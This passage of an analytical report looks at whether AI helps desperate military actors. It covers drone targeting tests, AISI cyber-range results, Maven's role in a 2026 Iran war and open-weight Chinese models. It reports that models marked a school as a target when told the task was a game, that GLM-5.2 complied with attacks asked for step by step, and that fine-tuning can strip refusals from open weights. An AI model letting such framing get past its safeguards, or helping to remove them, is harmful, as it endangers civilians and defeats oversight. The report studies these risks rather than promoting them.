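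The models did make some bad mistakes in the study. Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians in one scene, and several models marked surrendering soldiers. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school in 22 of 32 attempts. OpenAI's three models never did so when asked plainly, but marked it 9, 11 and 13 times when told it was a game. Even a commander who cared nothing for civilians would not want to waste scarce missiles on a school.

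General models are also too slow to guide a drone in real time and too large to run on its computers. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that the researchers saw a more immediate risk in using general models to label combat video in bulk to train small recognition systems. Ukraine needed volunteers and companies to do that work. A large model could do it much faster, but if it mislabelled an ambulance, the small system would learn to make the same mistake.

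### Network attacks

The newest models can carry out attacks on computer networks that slightly older ones can't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

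A month later a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. No one was defending either range.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours and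 a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The range was still easier than a well-run real network. Automated protection ran on its computers, but no security team watched for intruders, and the software lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, said the results offer no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because the models attempted kinds of security research it had not seen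 before.

An actor with GPT-5.6 Sol would have gained nothing from attacking Zero Energy, whereas one with either Astra model could have taken over the network for a few hundred dollars. Being months behind the best models matters far more for attacking a network than for recognising a truck. However, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, which an ordinary OpenAI customer can't do.

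### Which limits a stronger model removes

A stronger model helps only if the actor is short of something the model can supply. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports results for frontier and open-weight models on the same simulated tasks. The table compares the best-performing Claude model on each task with Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model.

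| Task | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Working out where a photo was taken: median error | 37 km | 385 km |
| The same task: share placed within 1 km | 23.7% | 16.7% |
| Working out where someone lives from a week of posts: median error | 20.1 km | 26.4 km |
| Writing drone guidance software: hits on a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 15% |
| The same task across all nine settings: hits | 20% | 1.6% |
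| Writing software to drop a payload on a stationary mark: flights within 5 m | Nearly all | 83% |

Small models can already handle perception on a drone, and their remaining errors seem to come largely from bad weather, camouflage and missing training images. Intelligence work on photos and messages benefits more from a strong model, though the open-weight model was close behind on some tasks. Speed may matter more than the remaining gap in accuracy. Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a file of social media posts that a person would need two and a half hours just to read. A regime with many intercepted messages and few analysts could therefore gain a lot. But the files were artificial, and a location that is off by 20 km is useless for aiming artillery. Anthropic also notes that its tests don't reproduce fixing a position on a battlefield in near real time.

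There is little evidence on how well models plan. A large model can break an order into tasks, as Scout's did, and this might help an army that has lost many of its staff officers. None of these tests compared a model's battle plan with an officer's, so it is unclear whether a stronger model would produce a better plan.

Cyber operations are limited by a shortage of skilled people, and a stronger model does remove that limit, at least on networks that nobody is monitoring. In a war, this helps much more against an army that manages its supplies on poorly maintained, connected computers than against a militia that uses handheld radios. A well-equipped enemy can also use the same models to find and fix its own weaknesses first.

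Weapons research is limited by the supply of engineers and factories. Anthropic's results suggest that a frontier model can do some of the engineers' work, and that an open-weight model can do only the easier jobs. All the models did badly when the simulated vehicle was camouflaged or took evasive action. The tests involved no real aircraft, and Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain a constraint for now. A frontier model's advantage in drone guidance may also matter less than the scores suggest, because an army that can buy a guidance module like Ukraine's for $100 doesn't need a model to write the software.

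A stronger model helps least with a shortage of shells and drones. If an army gets *N* drones a week and a fraction *h* of them hit, it scores *N* × *h* hits. Since *h* can't exceed 1, better guidance can multiply hits by at most 1/*h*. With 1,000 drones and a hit rate of 15%, the army scores 150 hits. Raising the rate to 75% brings this to 750, and perfect guidance would add only another 250. To do more damage than that, the army needs more drones or better targets. So small models may provide most of the available gain, if the hit rates that Ukrainian suppliers quote are roughly right.

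The need for soldiers is a little more flexible. In January 2026, one operator at a Florida range commanded three autonomous drones that destroyed three separate targets, according to the drone software company Auterion (Defence Industry Europe, *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*). If that works in combat, an army could manage with fewer drone operators. It would still need people to hold ground, carry supplies and guard prisoners.

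### Would much stronger AI decide wars?

These tests measure existing models, and some people expect much stronger ones to overcome the remaining limits. The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that such models would make wars easy to win. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) considers AI that makes better and faster decisions than people, and argues that enemies would still find ways to reduce its advantage.

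Weisiger argues in part that armies learn to be unpredictable. Suppose a convoy can take either of two roads and the enemy can ambush only one. If the convoy's commander tosses a coin, the ambush catches him half the time, however clever the enemy is. Weisiger cites the German conquest of France in 1940 as a real gamble of this kind. It succeeded, but if the French and British had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. He thinks an AI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail.

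This argument is good against prediction but weaker against spying. An enemy who has broken into the commander's phone can learn which road he chose, even if he chose it by flipping a coin. AI has also improved most clearly at network attacks. Weisiger accepts that cyber is the most plausible area for AI to greatly outperform people. But he argues that cyberattacks have never disabled an adversary's society, even though Russia had every reason to try in Ukraine, and that AI has no reliable way into computers kept physically separate from other networks.

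He wrote this in November 2025, before any model had completed The Last Ones. In late 2026 AI-assisted attacks hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, according to The Jakarta Post, and some of the British benefits department's online services were down for days. These attacks were serious but fell far short of disabling a society. The Zero Energy results make a damaging attack more likely, but they don't show that such an attack could decide a war.

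The opposing view is that past wars are a poor guide to what much stronger AI could do. Weisiger describes its supporters as expecting "wonder-weapons", such as a cyberattack that completely disarms the enemy or sensors that reveal everything on the battlefield. Anthropic is more cautious, but it also expects AI to speed up more kinds of military work. It says that models could cause geopolitical disruption if they become more innovative researchers, and mentions better algorithms for sensing in space and undersea warfare. AISI sees no evidence that progress in cyber capabilities will slow, and its own failed prediction about Zero Energy is a reason to distrust confident claims about what AI won't do next year.

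The disagreement is largely about whether defenders can keep up. Weisiger points out that each innovation in Ukraine has led to a countermeasure, and that even an excellent system would need constant replacement because it would draw so much fire. This pattern could end if AI found new attacks in hours and people needed months to respond. But defenders would have AI too, and the British tests didn't include any defenders. Tests on a range defended by a capable team with its own AI models would be much better evidence.

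For wars between well-prepared armies, Weisiger has the better case so far, because his opponents rely on abilities that no one has demonstrated. He is less reassuring about unequal wars, because he expects the gap between armies that use AI well and those that don't to grow, and a desperate actor will often be among those that don't. But a rebel group fighting a poor government with old computers might use AI better than the government does.

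His point about gambles also means something different for a leader who faces ruin. In the earlier example, a leader with a 10% chance of victory accepted a safe exile worth 15. If AI finds him a plan with a 20% chance of victory, fighting on is worth 20, so he refuses exile. He will still probably lose, so the AI is not war-changing in the sense used here, but it has prolonged the war.

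## The 2026 war with Iran: whether AI helps the weaker side or the stronger

In Ukraine, both armies had similar AI within about a year, but the war with Iran was more lopsided. When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, American planners had Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform. Iran had nothing comparable, as far as public reporting shows.

Analysts disagree about who gains from military AI. Some expect it to help the weaker side, because cheap software can stand in for staff and equipment that a poor army lacks. Others expect it to widen the stronger side's lead, because an army with more sensors, missiles and data gives the software more to work with. Karp, Palantir's chief executive, takes the second view. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes him describing a "have, have-not world" and arguing that a system as fast as Palantir's makes an adversary obsolete,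 though he has a commercial interest in that claim. If he's right, a desperate actor could get good AI and still fall further behind a stronger enemy.

### How Maven gets from a sensor to a proposed target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, at first to sort through drone video that nobody had time to watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the current platform works:

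1. It gathers data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals onto one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Image-recognition models look for possible targets and put a yellow box around each one. Analysts check the labels.
3. An officer selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel.
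4. The officer orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

The system can then review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

Maven speeds up only part of the planning. Intelligence staff still build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders for each unit. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes these stages and notes that Pentagon policy requires a person to select every target.

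Accounts differ on how much Claude, Anthropic's large language model, did within Maven. Air Force Times reports that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps people use Maven's other parts. Both accounts can be true, because a model that answers an officer's questions about a list of targets can easily end up ranking them. But much of the process didn't need a large language model. Defense One reports that Maven could already combine data and assess damage before Claude was added.

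### What the reported figures count

The best-known figure is that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026) traces it to Central Command. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven but gives no count from an earlier war for comparison. Planners had prepared target lists before the attack, so the figure isn't evidence that AI found 1,000 targets in a day.

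The pace soon dropped. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, as summarised by GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models and 5,000 with them. If so, the software could handle more than ten targets for each one American forces hit, and something else must have limited the pace, perhaps aircraft, munitions, time for review or a lack of targets worth hitting.

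Two other figures come from before the war. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Tech Brew applies this figure to the Iran war, saying AI "apparently" cut the team to about 20, but it was measured in an exercise without enemy fire. Probasco also reports that army leaders hoped in 2024 to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to fire.

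Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Its models have probably improved since then, and analysts are supposed to catch its mistakes.

Analysts did not catch the mistake that led to the strike on the school in Minab. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News's *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which also relies on Bloomberg's interviews with officials, reports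 that Maven helped staff do hours of work on target lists in minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and nobody from the civilian protection teams reviewed the site.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) describes the role of AI as unresolved. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. That may be true of the software, but in the Minab case staff used the time it saved to approve more targets instead of checking them.

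Such errors would also do more military harm to an army that is short of missiles. Two Tomahawks hit the school. A side with 50 missiles left would have wasted 4% of them because of one outdated database entry.

### What Iran used, and how the war stood in December

Iran fought mainly with missiles, drones and mines. Its commanders have claimed for years that some of their weapons use AI, but reports of the attacks don't show whether AI helped. The deadliest attack on American soldiers was a drone strike in Kuwait that killed six, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

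Deaths were spread very unevenly. By mid-April the fighting had killed at least 3,000 people in Iran and more than 2,100 in Lebanon, where Israel was fighting Iran's ally Hezbollah. It had killed 23 people in Israel, more than a dozen in the Gulf states and 13 American service members, according to WSOC-TV's *The Latest*.

But Iran could still fire missiles and drones after 38 days of bombing. In the hours after a ceasefire in April, the United Arab Emirates reported 17 ballistic missiles and 35 drones coming from Iran, and a drone hit an important Saudi oil pipeline, according to The American Conservative's *Ceasefire Day 1*. Iran also controlled the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About 135 ships a day passed through before the war. In the first days of the ceasefire, the data firm Kpler counted at least 12 in total, WTOP News' *The Latest* (2026) reported.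 Control of the strait gave Iran something to bargain with. Donald Trump called Iran's ten-point plan, which included Iranian control of the strait, "a workable basis on which to negotiate".

No lasting settlement followed. In late May negotiators tentatively agreed to extend the ceasefire by 60 days while both sides were still attacking each other, according to The Irish Times' *JD Vance confirms tentative US-Iran deal* (2026). In late June they agreed again to stop the attacks. At the start of December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, and Iranian officials threatened that nobody in the region would export oil if Iran couldn't, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). By 3 December an American naval blockade had redirected 163 commercial ships, CBS News reports, and Iran was claiming that tankers had hit mines in the strait. The same day the Houthis, Iran's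 allies in Yemen, claimed an attack that killed four senior Syrian soldiers working with Saudi-backed forces.

The war is poor evidence that AI helps the weaker side, since Iran's leverage came largely from geography. It is better evidence that a country far behind in AI can avoid defeat for nine months. Defense One argues that Maven made the Americans very good at hitting targets, but that no mechanism linked those targets to the aims of the war.

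American officials would answer that the speed of the strikes stopped Iran from rebuilding what it lost. The White House counted more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets among those struck, and Iran's attacks might have been much heavier without those strikes. It's hard to tell how much AI contributed to this. The Space Review's *When the orbital layer is the kill chain* (2026) argues that satellites did most of what AI is credited with. The United States would also have had far more aircraft and missiles than Iran even without AI.

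### Multiplying what an army has, or replacing what it lacks

AI can multiply the value of what an army already owns. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Software that screens the images first lets whoever has the satellites use far more of what they collect. An army with two reconnaissance drones has no such backlog, so it gains much less.

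AI can also make up for what an army lacks, such as trained analysts, staff officers or pilots, and this could favour the weaker side. With Maven, 20 people can do a targeting job for which the US Army once had 2,000, but the US Army could already do that job without AI. An army with only 20 trained analysts would gain a targeting cell that it could not have staffed before.

But the 20 people in the exercises also had satellite images and a direct link to units that could fire. Replacing the analysts does little for an army that lacks both. It can also shift the shortage from analysts to ammunition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, warn that artillery units with faster targeting will quickly run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. A rich army can send more shells, but a besieged one may just run out sooner.

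### A worked example of being outnumbered

Lanchester's square law, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War, estimates how much better a smaller force must be to match a larger one. Suppose sides A and B have *A* and *B* units, and each unit can fire at any enemy unit. Each unit of A destroys *a* enemy units a day, and each unit of B destroys *b*. Then A loses *bB* units a day and B loses *aA*.

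The difference *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant through the battle, because its rate of change is −2*abAB* + 2*abAB* = 0. If it starts positive, B runs out of units first. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a bigger force fires more and also takes longer to destroy.

If 1,000 units fight 2,000 of equal quality, their strengths are 1,000² = 1 million and 2,000² = 4 million, so the smaller force loses and about 1,730 enemy units survive. To break even, the smaller force would need each of its units to be four times as effective as an enemy unit.

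If both sides then get AI that makes them four times as effective, the strengths become 4 million and 16 million. The ratio is still one to four, so the smaller force loses anyway, but in a quarter of the time. Losing faster hurts a regime that is trying to hold out until a patron steps in or its enemy loses patience.

An AI head start helps the smaller force only while it lasts. Suppose 1,000 units face 2,000, and each unit of the larger force destroys one enemy unit every hundred days, while AI lets each unit of the smaller force destroy four. After 30 days, about 550 units face 1,100. The smaller force is still outnumbered two to one, and it will lose if the enemy then gets the same AI. With an eightfold advantage, it would match the enemy's numbers after about 18 days. But if the enemy copied the AI on day 10, about 840 units would still face 1,270 and lose. Ukraine's head start of about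 a year was long, but its advantage was probably much smaller than eightfold across the whole army.

The law assumes that effectiveness never changes and that nobody retreats, hides or gets reinforcements, and researchers who have fitted it to records of real battles have found at best a loose match. If soldiers fire blindly into an area, or only a few can fight at once on a narrow front, strength depends on numbers rather than numbers squared, so the smaller force needs only twice the effectiveness. By that logic, AI that reveals hidden targets could hurt a smaller force, because it turns blind fire into aimed fire, which makes numbers matter more.

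The law also fits the war with Iran badly, because Iran could close the strait to shipping without destroying the American navy. It needed to make shipping companies afraid of the strait, and a few mines could be enough to do that.

### Money, organisation and skill

A weaker side needs more than access to the software to use AI. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that how a new way of fighting spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, so few navies have built large carrier fleets. Suicide bombing costs very little, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not take it up, while newer ones with fewer settled habits did. High costs tend to protect rich states. When an innovation is cheap but requires a lot of organisational change,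 younger or more flexible organisations may benefit more.

Maven required both money and organisational change. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract has risen to almost $1.3 billion through 2029, according to AFCEA. A smaller system could cost far less, but the organisational changes would be harder to avoid. The 18th Airborne Corps' first test in August 2020 went poorly, and Maven became central to its targeting only in 2022. Probasco calls building the system perhaps more of an organisational feat than a technical one. At least 21 companies took part, working in 90-day cycles that followed the corps' exercises. When soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm worse, they could work with its developers to improve it.

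Even the American military has trouble with its data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco looked at extending this kind of software to ammunition supply and air mission planning, and found that the data would be a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of the necessary information is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats. A losing army probably has the same problem and fewer people to fix it.

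Desperation can make an army more or less willing to adopt new technology. In 2022 it helped overcome the Ukrainian army's attachment to paper maps. But a leader who fears a coup may not want all his officers to know where every unit is, since that would also help them organise against him.

Armed groups offer another test of Horowitz's argument. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code, costs them almost nothing, yet the September 2025 review of terrorist use found mostly experiments. Drones spread much faster. Kempkey and colleagues explain that people in war zones learn practical skills that open-source AI doesn't supply, such as using a weapon in real conditions and evading countermeasures. They cite a report that people linked to Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion for drone training, although cartel drone attacks had increased before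 that report.

So price probably isn't what held these groups back. A fighter can learn to fly a drone from another fighter and see at once whether it worked, while a chatbot's plan still takes people, materials and money to carry out. Kempkey and colleagues still think AI-assisted planning is likely to make attacks more frequent and more successful as AI agents improve. They are less sure that AI will take over the coordination that groups such as Hezbollah and their patrons built up over decades, because there is little evidence. Uptake so far may also look slower to outsiders than it is, since a group that uses AI well has no reason to advertise it.

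Another political scientist, Stephen Biddle, puts more weight on skill. In *Military Power* (2004) he argues that victory in land battles depends heavily on force employment, or how an army uses its troops and weapons. Troops who disperse, use cover and coordinate movement with covering fire can survive against much better weapons, while those who stay in the open lose more with each improvement in the enemy's technology.

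This is encouraging for a weaker side with good soldiers, because they can hide from AI without having AI themselves. Air Force Times quotes Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, as saying that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works much better in a large offensive against targets in plain view, which may include Iran's fixed bases. But a regime with a poorly trained army wouldn't get this benefit, and Biddle wrote about land battles rather than bombing campaigns. Still, Iran fired missiles and drones after 38 days of bombing, so some of its weapons must have survived.

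### Cheap drones and costly defences

The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* gives the basic case that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger sides. Building a large model from scratch is too expensive for most small states, but they can license a finished one and armed groups can use open-source models, so both benefit from research that others paid for.

Cheap drones make this case much stronger. By common estimates, a Shahed-type drone costs around $35,000 and an interceptor for the American Patriot system about $4 million, so the defender spends more than 100 times as much even if every shot hits. The attacker also needs only to get a few drones through, not to win a battle. Suppose a country launches 100 drones and the defenders shoot down 95. If better guidance and routing lower the interception rate to 90%, ten drones get through instead of five. This small improvement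 doubles the damage at little extra cost per drone, and it doesn't require an air force or a frontier model.

But the price of an interceptor matters less than the value of what it protects. A $4 million missile is worth firing if it saves a refinery. Defenders can also buy cheaper defences, as Ukraine has with microphones and interceptor drones, and AI can help them too. If it raises the interception rate from 90% back to 95%, it halves the damage. A stronger enemy can also bomb the launchers and factories before the drones are launched, which is where a system like Maven is most useful. And it can build cheap drones in larger numbers.

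But these responses help most when the defender has few places to protect. The Gulf states have ports, pipelines, refineries and bases spread over a long coast, and shipping companies may stay away after a few hits. Bombing factories also takes time, and a stock of drones already hidden can last for months.

The war with Iran supports the amplifying view when it comes to finding and striking targets in the open, because Maven was valuable to an army that already had the satellites, aircraft and missiles to use it. The levelling view fits better where a weaker side only has to make the war too expensive for its enemy. Iran did some of this with no clear help from AI, and better guidance could have helped it do more. A desperate regime therefore has a lot to gain from AI if it has thousands of drones and a coastline on a busy shipping lane, but very little if it is landlocked and has run out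 of drones.

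## Downloading an open-weight model: Kimi K3 and the Chinese releases of 2026

The easiest way to get a strong general model is to download one, which requires no theft, bribery or help from an ally. In 2026 the strongest models available for download came from Chinese companies. The largest was Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI in Beijing.

### What the companies released

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and sold hosted access from the first day. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the company published the weights eleven days later. They take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at any one time.

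Kimi K3's licence lets almost anyone use the model. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million over 12 months, but a regime fighting for survival would ignore that requirement even if it applied.

K3 had strong rivals. DeepSeek had released V4 Pro by April. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5 in February and GLM-5.2 in June, and GLM-5.3 was out by August.

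K3 is too big for most desperate actors to run themselves, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, but they could rent access to it. Willison found seven companies already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, mostly at the same price Moonshot charges. Customers who lose access through one host can try another, which they couldn't do with a closed model, and some hosts may not check their customers carefully.

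### How K3 compared with closed models

Moonshot AI reported results for K3 close to those of the best closed models of July. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, K3 scored 88.3, compared with 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, scoring 23.4 against Fable 5's 28.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 32.3. K3 beat both on one long coding test, but Moonshot AI disclosed that Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered Fable 5's score.

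Government testers found a much wider gap in hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), asked K3 to build a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never got as far as running its own code on the target, the step that lets an attacker take it over. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

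K3 did better on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network described earlier. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

### Measuring the gap in months

The usual way to measure an open model's lag is to find when a closed model first scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level, and by then Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

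The research institute Epoch AI combines many more tests in its Capabilities Index. It found that between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The gap had widened slightly from its October 2025 estimate of three months, or 7 points.

An 8-point gap is larger than a four-month lag suggests. It is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag in months and the gap in points can differ this much partly because closed models improve in jumps. In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. K2.6 was five months behind if counted from Gemini 3 Pro, but it scored lower than that model and only slightly higher than GPT-5,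 which was eight months older. The margins of error are also wide, and K2.6's true score could be anywhere from 148 to 159.

For cyber tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, then ran it on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the network result less because it has few such networks.

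CAISI has run broader tests, covering mathematics, science and software as well as hacking. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. The most recent estimate, from October 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model but covers only cyber ability.

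| Tester | Open model | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January–May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |

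### Why the same lag can be large or small

How much a lag of a few months matters to a commander depends on what changed in those months. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. GLM-5.2 came out in June but only matched a model from February, so it was four months behind and lacked those gains. The same lag would have mattered much less to its user a year earlier.

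How much the lag matters also depends on the length of the job. If the longest job the best model can finish doubles in length every *d* months, the limit for a model that lags by *L* months is shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a four-month doubling time and a six-month lag, that factor is about 2.8, so when the best model can finish jobs that take an expert 20 hours, the open model can finish jobs that take about seven. An actor with a five-hour job could then use the open model, but one with a fifteen-hour job would need the best model.

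An attacker can make up part of the difference by trying repeatedly. If K3 completes The Last Ones one time in ten, ten runs give about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Each run is cheap. AISI estimated that a long run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But one success in ten attempts is weak evidence of the true success rate, and on a defended network a failed attempt may warn the victim.

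An open model can also do a lot of damage without matching the most capable models. In October, Epoch AI reported that for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned the published fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An insurgency could afford that, though it would still need targets who use Firefox and have something worth stealing.

### Whether benchmarks flatter open models

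DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, a model about eight months old. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

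One explanation is that public questions and their answers leak into training data. Another is that developers work hardest on the tests everyone looks at. An American agency might also like Chinese models to look weak, though CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test to rule out mistakes in its set-up. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found a similar pattern when it compared separate sets of public and private tests, with the public ones understating the gap by almost a factor of two.

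Other errors make the gap look bigger than it is. The same post warns that testers who rent an open model from an outside host may get a degraded version. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Customers also find these models useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic its money, and says nobody could have claimed this of DeepSeek's much-publicised R1 in January 2025.

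*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) objects to using a single number for the gap because it hides which abilities the tests cover. This problem is worse in a war, since none of these benchmarks covers intercepted radio traffic in a local dialect or a brigade's fuel records. The private tests are probably a better guide to such work, because it is also unlike anything the developer practised on, and open models do worse on those tests.

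### Why nobody can take a release back

The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix a safeguard that fails, or withdraw the model. It gives up all of these controls when it publishes the weights, because people can then run copies on computers it doesn't know about. For a regime under sanctions, a large part of the appeal is that nobody can switch off its copy during an offensive.

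Whoever holds the weights can also remove the model's refusals. A model refuses a request because training made refusal the likely response, and the weights encode that tendency along with everything else the model learned. The holder can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance until the tendency fades. This takes very little compute compared with the original training, because the model already has the underlying knowledge.

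Often the holder wouldn't need to remove a model's safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but complied with every request to build an attack step by step.

Developers can test before release how dangerous someone else could make a model. OpenAI did this with its open-weight model gpt-oss, training a version for misuse before publishing the model in August 2025. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a warning from the machine-learning professor David Krueger that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If the model is hosted, a developer who misjudges the risk can correct the mistake after release.

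### Military use so far

In the best-known case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could do no more than point this out. The case showed that a licence can't stop an army from adapting a model. It is unclear whether the Chinese army ever used ChatBIT, and the underlying model, Llama 13B, was weak by today's standards.

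CSIS found that Russian developers adapt foreign open-weight models, which makes Russia the clearest case of a state at war doing so. Russia is not a desperate actor in the sense used here, but a desperate regime could do the same.

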